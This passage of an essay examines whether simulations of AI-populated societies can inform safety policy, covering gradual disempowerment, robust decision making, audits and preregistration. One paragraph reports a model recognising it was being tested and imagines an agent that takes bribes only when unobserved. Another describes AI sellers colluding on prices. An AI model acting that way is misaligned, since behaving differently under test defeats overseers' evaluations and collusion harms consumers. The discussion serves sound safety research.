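This society would still include people and institutions, and a simulation would have to represent them with the unreliable stand-ins that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed. Data on people who use AI today would be of limited help. The Singapore Consensus cites an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI, and nobody has observed how they would respond to it. People who already use it may also change their habits as its role grows, much as Lucas warned that people change their behavior when policy changes.

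The AI systems also keep changing. Developers often replace their leading models within months, and an experiment with thousands of runs can take about as long to design, run and publish. Its findings may not apply to the newer models, because a new model doesn't always behave like a more capable version of the old one. Llama 3, for example, exploited its opponents far more than Llama 2 did in the same game. Even a perfect study of today's agents might therefore be out of date by the time a government acts on it.

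A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested. It concluded that its evaluations could not reliably show whether the model was aligned, meaning that it pursued the aims its developers intended. Suppose an agent accepts bribes in 5% of its real dealings but never when it suspects a test. If it recognises that a simulated town is artificial, the simulation will show no bribery, however often researchers run it. The Singapore Consensus recommends removing clues that reveal a test. This is harder for a simulated society than for a single task, because a town where 20 years pass in an afternoon is obviously artificial.

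Finally, the outcome of most concern could happen only once. Suppose one model puts the chance of permanent human disempowerment by 2050 at 10%, and another puts it at 50%. If it hasn't happened by 2050, the evidence will favour the first model by only 1.8 to 1, because the first gave that result a 90% probability and the second gave it 50%. That is too little to settle which model is better. If it does happen, people may no longer be in a position to use that evidence.

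These objections rule out a direct test of the whole simulation, but researchers can still test its parts, as engineers test a bridge's steel before building the bridge. The parts first have to be specific enough to test.

### Would people push back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that existing scenarios of gradual harm are not specific enough. One of his two main targets is the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper by Kulveit and colleagues. In his reading, its feedback loops all make matters worse, and nobody organises effective resistance. He finds this implausible because people have often fought over new technology and redirected it.

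Jedlička wants scenarios to include the social processes through which people respond to AI. People may form movements for and against AI, countries may take different paths, and early choices may be hard to reverse. People also act on what they expect. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Jedlička therefore thinks the greatest disruption might come from the expectation of very advanced AI and not only from its arrival. A simulation that includes this process needs agents with beliefs about the future of AI, and evidence about how those beliefs change.

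A small example shows how much depends on whether people object. Suppose AI's share of a country's important decisions rises by ten percentage points a year. In one version nobody objects, while in the other people also take back a fifth of the decisions AI held at the start of each year.

| Year | AI's share without pushback | AI's share with pushback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% |
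| 3 | 30% | 24% |
| 10 | 100% | 45% |

After two years, the share of decisions that people make differs by two percentage points between the versions with and without pushback, which a survey could easily miss. After ten years, people make none of the decisions in the version without pushback and more than half in the other. The early data cannot show whether the scenario ends in disempowerment, so a modeller who leaves out pushback has assumed that it does.

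Jedlička's criticism is fair, but addressing it would make a simulation harder to test. He identifies processes without estimating their strength, and treats his historical comparisons mainly as illustrations. Each process he wants to add therefore requires another uncertain number. A simulation with all of them might end in disempowerment, revolution or prosperity, depending on values that nobody has measured. It would reflect the uncertainty better than a simulation without them, but would not yet be more useful as a forecast.

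### Testing on the past

Modellers could measure some of these values in earlier transitions. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, described a promising case in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet it missed out on most of the new wealth. As far as Duvenaud understands, it became slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer.

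The decline of landowners after 1750 bears on the dispute about whether property rights would protect people who own the AI economy but no longer work in it. A modeller could start a simulation with the property laws and fortunes of 1750 and see whether the landowners keep their share of the wealth. If they stay dominant, the simulation's property rules are suspect. But the modeller already knows the outcome and could adjust the rules until the simulation reproduced it, just as the designers of a housing model knew there had been a bubble. The comparison is also imperfect, because landowners remained voters, officers and employers, whereas the worry about AI is that people will have nothing the economy needs.

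Duvenaud is working on a way to keep such knowledge out. With Alec Radford, who helped create GPT, and others, he wants to train a language model only on text written before a certain date, such as 1930. The researchers would then ask it to write, for example, a newspaper headline from 1940 or a biography of a future leader. Because a language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, they could score it by how probable it found the headlines that newspapers printed. They would adjust the prompts and extra training that turn the model into a forecaster until it did well on the past. Then they would apply the same method to a model trained on text up to 2025 and ask about 2035.

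The effort is meant to avoid leakage, which occurs when a model's training data reveals how past events turned out. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), leakage robs past events of their value as a test of forecasting. The easy solution is to tell a modern model to ignore later events. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) gives a prompt that forbids the model to use anything published after a set date and requires it to date every fact it cites. Such rules can catch explicit references to later events. But a model trained on accounts of the 1929 crash could still pick out, from thousands of true facts about 1928, the few that turned out to matter.

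Models trained only on old text avoid leakage if their training data are clean. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a family of such models, each limited to data from before a known date. They regard the models' accuracy as a conservative lower limit on how well language models can forecast, since it includes only skill that doesn't depend on leakage.

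It is difficult to check that a model's training data contain no text from after its cutoff date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for this with questions about 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. If a model with a 1913 cutoff can answer questions about an event in 1950, its training data must include later text. But a wrong answer about 1950 is weak evidence that the data are clean unless the model can also answer questions about events before 1913, because a poor model fails on both. Even a correct answer about 1850 may come from a modern history book. The test also favours events that modern models can recall, since one of them helped to choose the events and score the answers.

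Historical models would also help with simulations of people. An agent whose language model was trained only on text written up to 1928 cannot reproduce accounts of the Great Depression. If a simulated town of such agents responded to mass unemployment much as real towns did, that would be far better evidence that the simulation is realistic than the same result from a model trained on histories of the period. The agents could still be poor imitations of people who did not write, because those people are underrepresented in the surviving text.

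Predicting the past well would still be limited evidence that a method works for a society full of AI systems. There are only nine decades between 1930 and 2020, and their countless newspaper headlines all describe one course of history. Researchers should reserve several of those decades for a single final test, or the whole record becomes calibration data. People also did the work and ran the institutions in every decade on record. A method could learn to predict wars, elections and inventions under those conditions and fail once people no longer filled those roles.

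### Predicting agents that already exist

Researchers can test predictions about AI populations without waiting for a whole society to change. The Singapore Consensus describes projects such as Conway and Moltbook, in which AI agents already act with considerable independence. Some of these agents earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs, as the agents in Zhang and Shang's worlds had to earn energy. A modeller could predict how often agents on such a platform will lend to one another if its operator doubles their running costs, and publish the prediction before the change. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of how a real population of agents had behaved and worked together. Modellers could check their simulations against records of this kind.

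The American COVID-19 forecasts show how to organise such a test. Each team would make a forecast every week for a year, giving 52 forecasts to score against the same kind of naive baseline. The weeks in which the operator changes a rule would be the most informative, because the baseline should then fail and a simulation with the right mechanism should not.

Prices would be another good subject for a test. Qian and Liu cite a simulation in which two AI sellers lowered their prices to compete when they could not communicate, but raised them almost to the monopoly level when they could. Darius and colleagues describe a similar danger in an imagined electricity market, where AI agents end up colluding without an explicit agreement. Once firms let AI agents set real prices, regulators could check whether prices rise after the agents become able to message each other.

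Testing predictions about people's reactions requires something to measure. One of Duvenaud's co-authors, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, is developing a Gradual Disempowerment Index for this purpose. Duvenaud thinks the work is very hard because it requires defining what it means for a group to want something, then estimating what would have happened if the group had been given more influence. Simpler signs may appear early. The Singapore Consensus cites a study of an internet forum about ChatGPT that found a sharp rise in posts about emotional dependence almost six months before journalists reported on it. A simulation of how people become attached to AI companions could have made a prediction about those posts.

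Governments could run such tests as they introduce AI. The Singapore Consensus suggests that field trials start small and expand gradually, as drug trials do. Suppose a country lets AI agents decide benefit claims in one district before extending the scheme. A modelling team could predict the number of errors, appeals and complaints there, then revise its simulation and predict the results for the next ten districts. If the second predictions were no better than assuming that the new districts would resemble the first, the simulation would have added nothing. If they were better, officials would have some reason to trust it for the next expansion of similar size, but much less reason to trust it for a national scheme, because a cascade that dies out among ten districts may keep spreading among 300.

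## Can a simulation guide decisions without predicting the future?

A government that introduces AI district by district can check a simulation against the results as it goes, but officials must make many decisions about AI before such a check is possible. Defenders of simulation argue that a model can improve those decisions without forecasting anything.

Epstein, a pioneer of agent-based modelling, gives the best-known version of this reply in *Why Model?* (2008). He argues that everybody already uses models, so when critics ask whether he can validate his, he asks whether they can validate theirs. A minister who expects riots if food prices rise has a mental model of how people would react, and it rests on assumptions just as a program does. But nobody can inspect the minister's assumptions, vary them or check whether they are consistent.

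Epstein lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model. A model can reveal which uncertainties matter most, identify the range of plausible outcomes, help train people who will have to respond to a crisis, or make arguments about policy more rigorous. It can also show researchers which data to collect. Physicists looked for radio waves because Maxwell's equations implied that they should exist. Similarly, Granovetter's riot model gives researchers a reason to ask about the most willing people in a crowd instead of the average. Epstein doesn't think prediction is impossible, and he accepts that models don't remove the need for judgement.

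### Can a model explain what it cannot predict?

Epstein argues that a model can explain something without predicting it. He writes that plate tectonics explains earthquakes, although nobody can use it to predict the time and place of the next one. Thompson and Derr (2009), in *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict*, reply that plate tectonics explains only about as much as it helps geologists predict. They can use it to predict roughly where earthquakes will happen, but not to predict the day a fault will slip or explain why it slipped on that day.

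The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because Thompson and Derr also reject the idea that modellers should be fortune-tellers. They require only that a model lead researchers to expect something they hadn't noticed and show them where to look for it.

A model can help someone choose between policies without forecasting when events will happen, but it has to support conditional predictions about what each policy would change. For example, a city that adopts a strict building code doesn't need to know the date of the next earthquake, but it does need good reason to think that stronger buildings will survive one better.

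### Showing how something could happen

Some models are useful because they refute a claim that something cannot happen. Thompson and Derr illustrate this with Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. The model town is half black and half white, and its residents all favour mixed neighbourhoods but don't want to feel isolated. If the town assigns homes at random and each family has eight neighbours, about 3.5% of families will by chance have no more than one neighbour of their own race. Some of these families ask to move, and the town assigns them another vacant home at random. Their moves can leave other families isolated, and those families then move too. The town drifts towards segregation although nobody wanted it.

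The model shows that segregation isn't proof that people want it. It doesn't show how any real town became segregated, since discriminatory laws and lending could have the same result. Philosophers call this kind of model "how-possibly". Thompson and Derr use it to predict that segregated neighbourhoods contain many tolerant people who are embarrassed to live there. They suspect that research would confirm this, but they didn't test it.

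*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) does something similar for AI policy, using equations for a few players instead of a simulated crowd. One company builds a general-purpose AI system, another adapts it for a particular use, and they bargain over how to share the revenue. In this model, a weak safety rule that applies only to the adapter can backfire.

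A weak safety rule could backfire if it leads the builder to rely on the adapter. Suppose that without a rule the builder would do six units of safety work and the adapter one, making seven. If a rule obliges the adapter to bring the total up to five, the builder can cut its own work to two and leave the other three to the adapter, so the total falls to five. Laufer and colleagues find that stronger rules covering both companies can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its share. The model gives officials a reason to check whether a weak rule could reduce safety work, although it can't show how often such rules backfire.

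Language models make it easy to mistake a reproduced pattern for an explanation. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, grade simulations by what the modeller has committed to. Take a simulated social network whose agents become polarised:

- At level 0, the modeller has no particular pattern in mind and is only trying out the software.
- At level 1, the modeller defines polarisation and shows that the agents produce it.
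- At level 2, the modeller also proposes a cause, such as a feed that promotes popular posts, and states which parts of the program stand for which parts of a real platform.
- At level 3, the modeller adds evidence, such as survey data on users' views.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a level 1 simulation can't be used to test a policy. The polarisation might come from the wording of the prompts, the pattern of contacts or the feed, and a modeller who can't tell these causes apart can't say whether changing the feed would help. They cite the philosopher Carl Craver's observation that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply, but not in the way most people do it. Yet they find that many researchers show their agents are believable and then use the simulation to explore untried situations.

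The scale grades how far a modeller has opened the model to being proved wrong, and a high grade doesn't mean that the model is right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that any piece of evidence is enough to reach level 3, so a poor model supported by one survey can get the same grade as a good one.

Even a wrong model can help people who know the subject well. Zhao and colleagues describe a year-long project in which researchers designed language-model simulations with a university's emergency planners. The planners doubted that the simulations could predict anything, but when agents behaved unrealistically, they could point out what was missing, such as wheelchair ramps. This let them put into words things they knew but hadn't listed. Experts on a society run largely by AI would have much less experience to draw on when correcting a simulation.

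### Choosing without knowing the odds

Robust decision making, first developed at the RAND Corporation, is a method for using models under deep uncertainty. Its users start with a set of policies and ask in which futures each would fail, rather than estimating what will probably happen and then looking for the best policy, as planners often do. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* recommends the method for AI, on the grounds that generating thousands of scenarios makes more sense than preparing for the one to three that seem most likely.

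Suppose a government has to decide how to regulate AI agents that can spend money without asking anyone. Its analysts would work through five steps:

1. They write down the policies, the uncertainties, the measures of success and the model that connects them. Policy A leaves the agents alone, B makes owners register them and report accidents, and C requires a licence for each agent. The uncertainties include how fast agents spread and how often they cause accidents, each with a plausible range.
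2. They run the model for each policy across many combinations of the uncertain inputs. Five inputs with ten values each give 100,000 futures, so analysts often run a sample spread across the ranges.
3. They set a limit, such as $10 billion in losses, and look for what the failures have in common. Suppose policy A exceeds the limit in 900 of 10,000 futures, and 800 of those have both fast-spreading agents and frequent accidents. If 1,000 futures fit that description, it covers 89% of the failures, and 80% of the futures that fit it are failures.
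4. They compare the policies and look for one that does tolerably well almost everywhere.
5. They choose signs to watch and thresholds that would trigger a change, such as moving from B to C if reported accidents pass a certain rate. They add this combined policy to the list, along with any futures that critics think are missing, and run the model again.

Analysts often compare policies by regret, the difference between a policy's loss in some future and the loss under whichever policy would have been best there. One common rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose the model gives these losses, in billions of dollars, with the regret in brackets:

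| Policy | Future 1: rare accidents | Future 2: occasional accidents | Future 3: frequent accidents | Largest regret | Largest regret without future 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no rules | 1 (0) | 7 (2) | 20 (14) | 14 | 2 |
| B: registration | 4 (3) | 5 (0) | 8 (2) | 3 | 3 |
| C: licences | 8 (7) | 7 (2) | 6 (0) | 7 | 7 |

B wins, because a government that chose it would not lose more than $3 billion beyond the unavoidable minimum in any of the three futures. If the modeller had left out the future with frequent accidents as too far-fetched, A would have won. If a critic adds a fourth future in which A, B and C lose $30 billion, $20 billion and $6 billion, their regrets there are $24 billion, $14 billion and zero, and C wins. Each policy is the robust choice for some list of futures, and the calculation can't show which list is right.

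The choice also depends on which policies are compared. Suppose somebody adds a complete ban, D, with losses of 30, 30 and 0 in the original three futures. Nobody would choose D, since its largest regret is 29. But adding it lowers the smallest possible loss in future 3 from 6 to 0. B's largest regret then rises to 8 while C's stays at 7, so C now wins.

A defender can answer that the calculation is meant to inform a judgement about what is likely, and that it makes this judgement easier. If rare and occasional accidents are equally likely, B has the lowest average loss whenever the chance of frequent accidents is between 4% and 60%. Two officials who put that chance at 10% and 50% can therefore agree on B.

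### Thousands of futures for one river

Planners used this method on the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people. In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation, which helps manage it, and seven states began studying whether the river could meet their needs over the next 50 years. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) describes this as deep uncertainty because projections of flow and demand varied widely, users had conflicting priorities, and the region was in a drought whose length and severity nobody had expected.

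The analysts combined possible river flows, some based on past records and others on climate models, with six demand scenarios and two ways of operating the reservoirs, which gave 23,508 futures. For each one, a model of the river and its reservoirs calculated month by month, up to 2060, whether Lake Mead's water level would stay above 1,000 feet and whether enough water would reach the southern states.

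Under existing policy, the southern states were in danger when the long-run flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) and flows also averaged below 13 million during an eight-year drought. Such conditions had already appeared in the historical record, so planners could take the danger seriously without believing any climate projection.

The analysts then tested four packages of measures, such as conservation, recycling waste water and desalination. Once a year, a simulated manager checked two lake levels and the previous five years of flow, and started the next measure on the list when they fell below set thresholds. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package that favoured environmental measures cost about $5 billion but protected the lake less well.

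A later analysis measured regret by how much extra water the lake would have needed. Continuing as before did worst in dry futures, and taking every measure regardless of conditions did worst in wet ones. The adaptive plans were more balanced, but they still did too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, because a few dry years don't reveal how many more will follow. The analysts also concluded that if planners saw a 30% chance of a severe decline in supply, the whole list of measures would probably be inadequate, and planners would have to consider bigger changes, such as water markets.

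The states and the bureau went ahead with the measures that carried the least regret. *Climate models guide billion dollar water infrastructure* reports that the exercise encouraged those who depend on the river to work together. It also describes an intake tunnel deep under Lake Mead, which opened in 2015 and cost about $1.5 billion with its pumping station. Its designers considered scenarios for the lake's level. This is evidence that planners found the method helpful, but it is much harder to know whether they made better decisions than they would have with ordinary planning, since nobody can rerun the decade without the method.

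The river also suits the method unusually well, because most of the uncertainty was about rainfall and demand, while the model mainly tracked water moving between reservoirs under known rules. Analysts have also applied the method to international clean energy policies, where the relationships being modeled are much less certain. They tested seven policies in 3,600 futures, which combined 12 climate scenarios with 300 sets of assumptions about technology, and no policy was robust in all of them. This is a closer precedent for AI policy, because the results depended on how technology would develop and spread, and nobody can check a model of that over a century in advance.

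### What would it take to do this for AI?

*Rebooting AI Governance* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a user named Utilon, proposes the same method for AI, built around an agent-based model. The model would simulate developers, governments, international bodies, the public and AI systems themselves. A search algorithm would discard a policy if another did better on one measure and no worse on the rest. For example, a policy that led to 12 accidents and cost $6 billion would be discarded if another led to 10 accidents and cost $5 billion, but one that led to 12 accidents and cost $3 billion would be kept because it costs less. Analysts would then test the remaining policies in tens of thousands of futures.

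Utilon calls the outline rough. When a reader asked for an example of the method in use, Utilon replied that nobody had yet applied it to AI governance. The method's prospects depend on whether anyone could fill in the lists.

The levers are the easiest part. Utilon suggests ten, including audits, licences for developers, monitoring of the chip supply and better security at AI companies, and governments could use most of them. But a modeller also has to specify what each lever does. In the simulated market for AI benchmarks that Dave and colleagues built, an audit cuts research efficiency by 15% for three rounds, and a sanction cuts funders' allocations by 10%. Both figures are the team's assumptions. To find out whether a real audit cuts a developer's research efficiency by 2% or 40%, a modeller would have to study real audits.

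Measures of success are harder to define. Analysts could count accidents and estimate the cost of compliance. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025), which proposes a similar "policy simulation laboratory", would also track side effects such as market concentration and firms that comply only for show. But Utilon's list also includes how well AI systems' behaviour matches human values, and there is no agreed way to measure that across a society.

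The biggest problem is choosing the range of values to test. Planners on the Colorado could begin with records of past flows, but Utilon's nine uncertainties include the number of secret laboratories working on artificial general intelligence and the public's willingness to push back. One analyst might try between zero and three secret laboratories and another between zero and 50, with no data to show which range is reasonable.

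When catastrophe is possible, the most extreme entry can also decide the result. If somebody adds a future to the regret table in which only licences prevent a disaster that costs $10,000 billion, C wins, whatever the other futures contain. If somebody else then adds a future in which licences delay a cure for an equally costly pandemic, all three policies have about the same largest regret. A future in which every policy ends in the same disaster has no effect, because no choice would have been better. To decide between A, B and C, officials would have to judge how likely these futures are, which they had already found too difficult.

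Computing costs would affect whether the agents follow coded rules or use language models. Testing three values for each of the nine uncertainties, with each of the ten levers on or off, would take about 20 million runs. If coded rules took a second per run, 1,000 processors would finish in under six hours. With language-model agents, at Larooij and Törnberg's $100 a run, the bill would be about $2 billion. A search algorithm would need far fewer runs, but the method still favours coded rules, so the modeller must again decide which rules people follow.

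Planned triggers are the part most worth copying. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) likewise argues that regulators should treat their rules as provisional and have the authority to change them as they see the results. A government could announce in advance the rate of serious accidents at which it would require licences. It would have to leave itself time to act, because if the rate doubles every four months and licences take a year to introduce, the rate will be eight times the trigger level by the time the licences apply.

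### Wrong in every run

Running a model 10,000 times with different inputs does not protect against a wrong structure. In the AI tool example, an analyst who models only imitation will find that halving contact slows the spread in every run, and will call the measure robust even if the tool actually spreads because of its price.

*Bootstrapping Knowledge About Social Phenomena Using Simulation Models* (Edmonds, 2010) argues that any simulation of social phenomena contains many assumptions that evidence doesn't directly support, and that hopes for general models of society are therefore ill-founded. *Simulation Modeling as a Policy Tool* (Furtado, 2023) recommends simulation to governments, but warns that a model that omits the main mechanism can be useless or hazardous.

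Analysts can respond by including rival model structures among the futures they simulate. If they ran the imitation, price and half-and-half models equally often, the measure would fail in a third of the runs and they would see why. This works for any disagreement somebody has already stated, but it would not have helped the people who modelled bank failures before 2008 unless one of them had thought to include a run on money-market funds.

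Epstein would reply that people who reject a flawed explicit model fall back on a flawed implicit one. A minister's intuition can leave out the same mechanism, and it has no code that others can check for the gap. This is a good argument against the view that doing without a model is safer. But colleagues may find a minister's intuition easier to question than a result backed by 10,000 runs.

### When a simulation persuades too well

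Officials may also trust a simulation more than the evidence for it justifies. The emergency planners in the university project became more willing to consider the simulations' other results after the researchers tested the simulations against a real graduation ceremony. A good match with the ceremony is some evidence that the simulations are accurate for crowds at ceremonies, but much weaker evidence that they are accurate for crowds escaping a fire.

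According to Furtado, when a model reaches an official, probably nobody outside the team that built it has audited or tested it, only a handful of people can run it properly, and sometimes only the programmer fully understands the code. Officials may then use it for a purpose its builders never intended. Furtado's case for simulation is that building a model helps people understand and discuss a problem, but that is a poor reason to rely on the model's numbers.

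Modellers can add to the confusion by changing their claims. Zhao and colleagues cite the philosopher Eckhart Arnold, who complains that modellers respond to criticism by saying their work was only exploratory, without specifying its limits. His example is more than 30 years of simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which he says produced practically no successful applications to real cases. Robert Axelrod, who made those simulations famous, had suggested that advice to players of the game might also help national leaders.

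Zhao and colleagues also argue that Imperial College's COVID-19 model influenced governments more than it was fit to. This example is weaker, because the model's headline projection of deaths hardly depended on the details of the simulation.

None of these cases compares officials who watched a simulation with officials who read the same assumptions on paper, so they can't show how much the simulation adds. An experiment could make that comparison. The danger is probably greatest with language-model agents, which give fluent reasons for what they do. Robust decision making offers some protection because analysts present the futures in which a policy fails rather than a single story.

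RAND also uses human players to prepare officials for advanced AI. Girven reports that his team has run 52 two-hour exercises, based on nine scenarios, in which policymakers, researchers and industry leaders respond to a crisis involving artificial general intelligence. He says the aim is preparedness, not prediction. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. Real people play the roles, so nobody has to write rules for how a minister reacts.

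Human players can't cover many futures, though. The 52 exercises took more than 1,400 player hours, and at that rate it would take over 600,000 hours to play through as many futures as the Colorado study examined. Playing through an imaginary pandemic is also vivid, so players may leave thinking such a pandemic is more likely than the evidence suggests. Analysts could combine the two methods by using a fast simulation to find the few futures in which policies differ most, then asking officials to play those.

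## What would safety researchers need before relying on a simulation?

The evidence a simulation needs depends on how people want to use it. A team choosing scenarios for a crisis exercise needs much less evidence than a government that wants to regulate AI suppliers based on a simulated result.

### Three kinds of claim

Ye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim. One is the exploratory probe, which identifies a possibility worth studying, for example that an outage at one AI supplier might stop firms that don't use it. Even for this kind of claim, they want researchers to show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or language model. Dave and colleagues make only exploratory claims for their simulated benchmark market, which they call a hypothesis generator.

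A mechanism claim is an explanation of why something happens, such as that outages spread mainly because firms have no substitute ready. Researchers have to check that the explanation still holds when the agents, their memory, their interactions or their surroundings change.

A policy claim is about what an intervention would achieve, for example that limiting how many firms rely on one supplier would halve the chance of a systemic failure. Ye and colleagues hold these claims to the highest standard because readers may take a simulated effect for a prediction about the real world. They also ask for more evidence when the stakes are high or the simulation is open-ended. A modeller has more choices to make when simulating a town where agents talk freely than when simulating a game with fixed payoffs.

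### What an audit would vary

Their audit scheme, TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), lists the design choices that researchers should consider changing:

| Level | Design choices to vary |
|---|---|
| Agents | The language model and its settings, the personas, how agents form beliefs, what they remember |
| Interactions | Who meets whom and in what order, what agents can see and do, how a policy reaches them |
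| Whole system | The network, the institutions and platform rules, the number and mix of agents |

TRAILS also covers changes to how the program describes the simulated situation to the language model, when the situation itself stays the same. Researchers might turn a transcript into a summary, swap the order of two instructions or rename Agent A as Alice. The persona layouts that shifted cooperation by 76 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma are another example.

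Ye and colleagues limit the scope of a claim if the simulation's result changes with a real social condition, such as the pattern of contacts in their echo-chamber study, but they treat the claim as failed if the result changes with wording or layout. An audit can therefore find that a claim is robust, limited in scope, or sensitive to implementation, or that the evidence is inconclusive.

Deciding which changes should matter takes judgement. Ye and colleagues classify the number of posts an agent sees as irrelevant to claims about echo chambers, but real platforms differ in how many posts they show. Someone who classified that number as relevant would interpret the same result as a finding about platforms.

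Nobody can vary everything, so they suggest starting with the choices most likely to produce the claimed effect, trying a wide range of alternatives for each, and using several language models. Testing one agent alone can be misleading. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a larger study by the same team, found that interaction between agents sometimes magnified and sometimes dampened an agent's sensitivity to a change, depending on the model and the change.

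Ye and colleagues add that even a robust result needs outside evidence before it can support a claim about human behaviour.

### Seven things to ask for

A safety researcher could ask for the following before relying on a simulation:

1. A full published description, which exposes choices that a reader would otherwise have to guess.
2. Open code, which lets others find programming errors.
3. A sensitivity analysis that includes design choices, to catch results that depend on incidental details.
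4. Rival models of the same question, to catch conclusions that depend on one assumed mechanism.
5. A simple baseline, to show whether the simulation adds anything.
6. Predictions registered before the outcome, to catch results that the researchers tuned afterwards.
7. A stated result that would make the authors withdraw the claim, so that they can't explain away every failure.

The usual format for the description is the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts and Details), which ecologists developed and which has seven elements. For Granovetter's riot, these would include the model's purpose, the order in which people act, the starting crowd and the exact rule for joining. From the rule, a reader could tell whether a person with threshold 2 needs to see two rioters or three. *The ODD protocol for describing agent-based and other simulation models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020)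 added sections on why the builders designed the model as they did and how they evaluated it. A supplement, Grimm's *Describing simulation experiments* (2020), recommends a further section on calibration, experiments and analysis.

Modellers use the protocol unevenly. According to *VISA* (2026), many published descriptions are incomplete, and ordinary prose can be read in different ways. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) compares the problem to a tragedy of the commons, because everybody would benefit if all modellers documented their work, but each has to spend their own time on it.

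Language-model agents need a longer description, because a prompt replaces the coded rule. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) extend the protocol in *ODD+LLM* to cover the exact text of the prompt, how the program inserts an agent's memories, how it turns the answer into an action, and what it does when it can't interpret the answer. They checked whether a reader could work out these details for 28 published simulations. About 77% of the details on building prompts and interpreting answers were at least partly missing, and no paper fully described its main request to the language model.

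The figure is rough because one person did the scoring with a new method. The nine papers that drew policy conclusions averaged 0.72 out of 2 for describing that main request, compared with 1.00 for the 11 that explained mechanisms. Ye and colleagues' standard requires the reverse, although the difference could be due to chance with so few papers.

Downes and colleagues also rebuilt a published naming game to see whether such details matter. In the game, 24 agents repeatedly meet in pairs and choose one of two letters, gaining points for a match and losing points otherwise, until the group settles on one letter. The original paper mentions that its prompt addresses the language model as an outside observer predicting a player's choice. With that prompt, seven of 20 runs settled on the letter M. When the team addressed the model as the player, all 20 did, about three times as fast. They used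 a different language model from the original study, so this shows only how sensitive their version was. But someone who missed that detail when rebuilding the game would have reported a different finding. Six other variations made no detectable difference, though 20 runs each were too few to detect a small one.

Open code would help people find mistakes like the one in the Oxford economic model, where nobody paid for government borrowing, but it doesn't show how the researchers arrived at the final version. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that they may have tried many prompts and models before settling on the combination that worked. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number just seen. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse. A researcher could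 have picked three models from different companies that all behaved like people and presented them as a robustness check.

Before relying on a simulation, safety researchers would need a list of all its versions, written before any were run, and a report of the results from every one. Ye and colleagues include this step in their Audit Card, a form for recording an audit.

The failures described in earlier sections are the reason to compare a simulation with rival models and baselines. The imitation and price models of an AI tool fitted the same data but gave conflicting results for the policy. A one-line formula forecast Austria's GDP as well as a simulation of the whole population did. Li and Tao complain that studies of language-model agents often present a few selected transcripts, with little comparison against explicit baselines or information on how much the runs differ.

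Researchers would also need to see a simulation compared with a simple forecast. *AI-Empowered Data-Driven Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* (Onggo, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of migration in Burkina Faso whose agents follow rules that a machine-learning program drew from a survey. The simulation's average error was 8.8%, compared with 10.1% for a conventional agent-based model. That is a modest improvement over another complicated model, and a reader would also want to know the error from assuming that migration continues at its past rate.

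### Writing the prediction down first

Psychologists began registering their study plans in advance after many published findings could not be reproduced. Vaccaro cites a large 2015 project that repeated published experiments. 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Researchers who register their plans tend to report smaller effects and more experiments that found no effect, as one would expect if registration limits selective reporting.

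In Vaccaro's template, researchers state the exact version of the language model, the full prompts, the rules for discarding answers and the statistical test. They also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) proposes a similar plan for statistical models that make predictions, with the first part due before anyone trains or tests a model.

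Horton and colleagues object that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can quietly rerun an experiment until they like the result. Another objection is that researchers can try many versions first and register only the one that worked. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie about this, but thinks a dated record makes lying riskier.

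Some researchers already record predictions before running an experiment. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) describes a group experiment with language models in August 2026. Before running it, the researchers saved a file containing a numerical prediction, 0.435 give or take 0.03, and the criteria for judging it. They recorded a digital fingerprint of the file to show that it had not changed. They used no outside registry, so readers have to trust the team's own records, and they say they calculated some of their other predictions after the experiments.

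That prediction concerned how language models would behave in an experiment. To support a policy claim, researchers would also have to register predictions about the world outside the simulation. A team could correctly predict what its simulated firms will do and still be wrong about real ones.

A withdrawal condition, which states the result that would make researchers give up their claim, is stricter than any of these schemes. Researchers using the Audit Card decide beforehand what would count as preserving their claim, and Vaccaro's template includes a decision rule. A withdrawal condition would prevent a common retreat, in which modellers whose prediction fails say that they were only exploring.

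### One finding, item by item

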